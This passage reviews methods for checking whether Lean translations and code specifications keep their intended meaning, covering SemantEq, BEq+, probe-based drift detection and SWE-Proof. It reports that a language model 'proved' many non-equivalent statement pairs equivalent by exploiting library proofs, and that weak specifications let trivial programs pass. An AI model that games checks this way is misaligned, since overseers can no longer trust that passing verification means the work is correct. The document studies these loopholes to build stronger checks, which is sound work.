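A successful search can also mislead. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib has proofs of both, so a program can assume either statement, ignore it and prove the other from the library. Each statement therefore formally implies the other. Requiring the assumed statement's name to appear in the proof doesn't prevent this, because a proof can mention a statement without needing it. More unrelated pairs of true statements pass as the prover improves.

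SemantEq restricts the proof itself. One statement must turn into the other through a chain of permitted steps, with a second chain leading back. The steps are:

- rearranging the logic, for example by swapping two conditions
- replacing an expression by means of an equation or an "if and only if" theorem in the library
- changing or filling in a variable
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one part of an "and"

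The program examines the full proof that Lean checks, not just the commands that produced it. As one of several safeguards, it removes the first statement and repeats the steps. If the second statement still follows, the first was not needed, and the program rejects the proof.

The table compares SemantEq's automatic search with BEq+, a version of BEq that uses no language model. Both judged 1,303 pairs from a human-labelled benchmark.

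| Labels | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq | 100% | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The published labels give the fairer comparison. Li and colleagues reviewed only the pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 of them to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of those 102 because their own programs had not accepted them. People made every final decision, and some of the original labels may well have been wrong, but a review that starts from the pairs a method missed tends to raise that method's recall. SemantEq leads under both sets of labels, though its lead in recall is small.

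The difference was much larger on 100 non-equivalent pairs that the researchers assembled to test the safeguards. BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none. BEq+ accepted all 18 pairs in which one statement had an extra true claim, and 13 of the 14 that paired a statement with an unrelated true fact. The set also included every non-equivalent benchmark pair that BEq+ was known to accept, so 54% is not its usual error rate.

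Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. Under two prompts that asked only for a proof that compiles, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. A second program, which checks finished proofs against similar rules, accepted none of the 104 pairs under any prompt. Under the best prompt, the program accepted 81.1% of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 65.4% for the automatic search.

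The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 104 pairs, 88 were reviewed partly because this same program had not certified them in both directions, so only the other 16 fairly test whether it makes mistakes. The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove so many non-equivalent pairs "equivalent" doesn't depend on how the program judged them.

Like BEq, SemantEq still passes a translation that copies a mistake in the reference. Neither method can replace the graders in *Beyond Compilation*, because no references exist there.

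### Labelled changes of meaning

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests a method that needs no reference translation. A language model writes *probes*, which are short statements that should follow from the original, imply it, or do neither. Lean then tests how each probe relates to the translation. For example, if the original is "every prime greater than 2 is odd" and the translation drops "greater than 2", the translation implies that 2 is odd. The original does not, so the probe "2 is odd" exposes the missing condition.

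The Driftbench benchmark has 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, with controlled labels for changes of meaning ("drift"), such as a dropped condition or a swap of "for every" and "there exists". The probes caught 89.6% of the drifted translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model grader caught 63.3% of the drifted translations, and type checking caught 41.2%.

The last figure is odd because Mohammad and Sheikh define drift as a change that leaves the statement well typed, so a type check should catch none of it. The 41.2% suggests that many of the drifted statements don't compile. Any method that runs Lean first would catch those easily, and the 89.6% may overstate how well probes detect the changes that a compiler misses.

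The method also has a version of BEq's problem. If the prover can prove a true probe from the library alone, the probe follows from any translation, so it can't distinguish between two true theorems. The 30-second limit on each search makes this less likely, but a stronger prover would make it more likely. A model also has to translate each probe from English into Lean, and that translation can change the meaning too.

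### Specifications for code

The same difficulty arises in proving that a program is correct, which requires a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do. In one task from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a plotting library cuts off part of a chart because it miscalculates the chart's boundaries. The specification requires every point to lie inside a box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program that always drew an enormous box could pass.

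Ma and colleagues built such specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. In the strictest settings, the model submits both a Python patch for the actual project and a program that provably meets the specification. The verifier can't read the patch, so three model graders vote on whether it does the same thing as the proved program.

When the model received a correct specification, the graders accepted the match between the patch and the proved program in 99.3% of the cases they judged. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that mismatched patches are not inflating the scores, but graders that accepted almost everything would produce the same result. Testing the graders on patches deliberately made to differ from the proved program would distinguish between these explanations.

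Giving the model a correct specification raised the average share of problems solved across three verification systems from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model wrote its own specification, the share stayed at about 85%. It could usually prove that its program met the specification it had written, but the specification often left out part of the task.

A separate panel of model auditors passed only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from the problem description alone. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was covering too few of the functions that had to change, so a program could meet the specification and still leave the problem unsolved.

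To check this audit, Ma and colleagues had a stronger model repeat it on specifications written during the evaluation, without seeing the first verdicts. The stronger model's three independent votes agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 overall and 0.86 on whether the specification covered the whole task. This agreement doesn't establish that the votes were correct, and the check didn't cover the graders that accepted 99.3% of the matches.

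The hidden tests are a more independent comparison. The odds that a patch passed them were 13.5 times as high when its specification passed the repeated audit as when it did not. In the original audit, 92.3% of specifications from unsolved problems failed, as did 50.5% of those from solved problems. A model can therefore fix a problem without being able to state formally what the fix should achieve.

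When the correct patch is known, a program can partly test whether a specification has the intended meaning. Ma and colleagues required the corrected program to pass verification and the original faulty one to fail. They also made small changes to the corrected program, such as replacing one operator with another, and required the verifier to reject at least 80% of the altered versions. An agent working on a new problem has no correct program to run these tests on.
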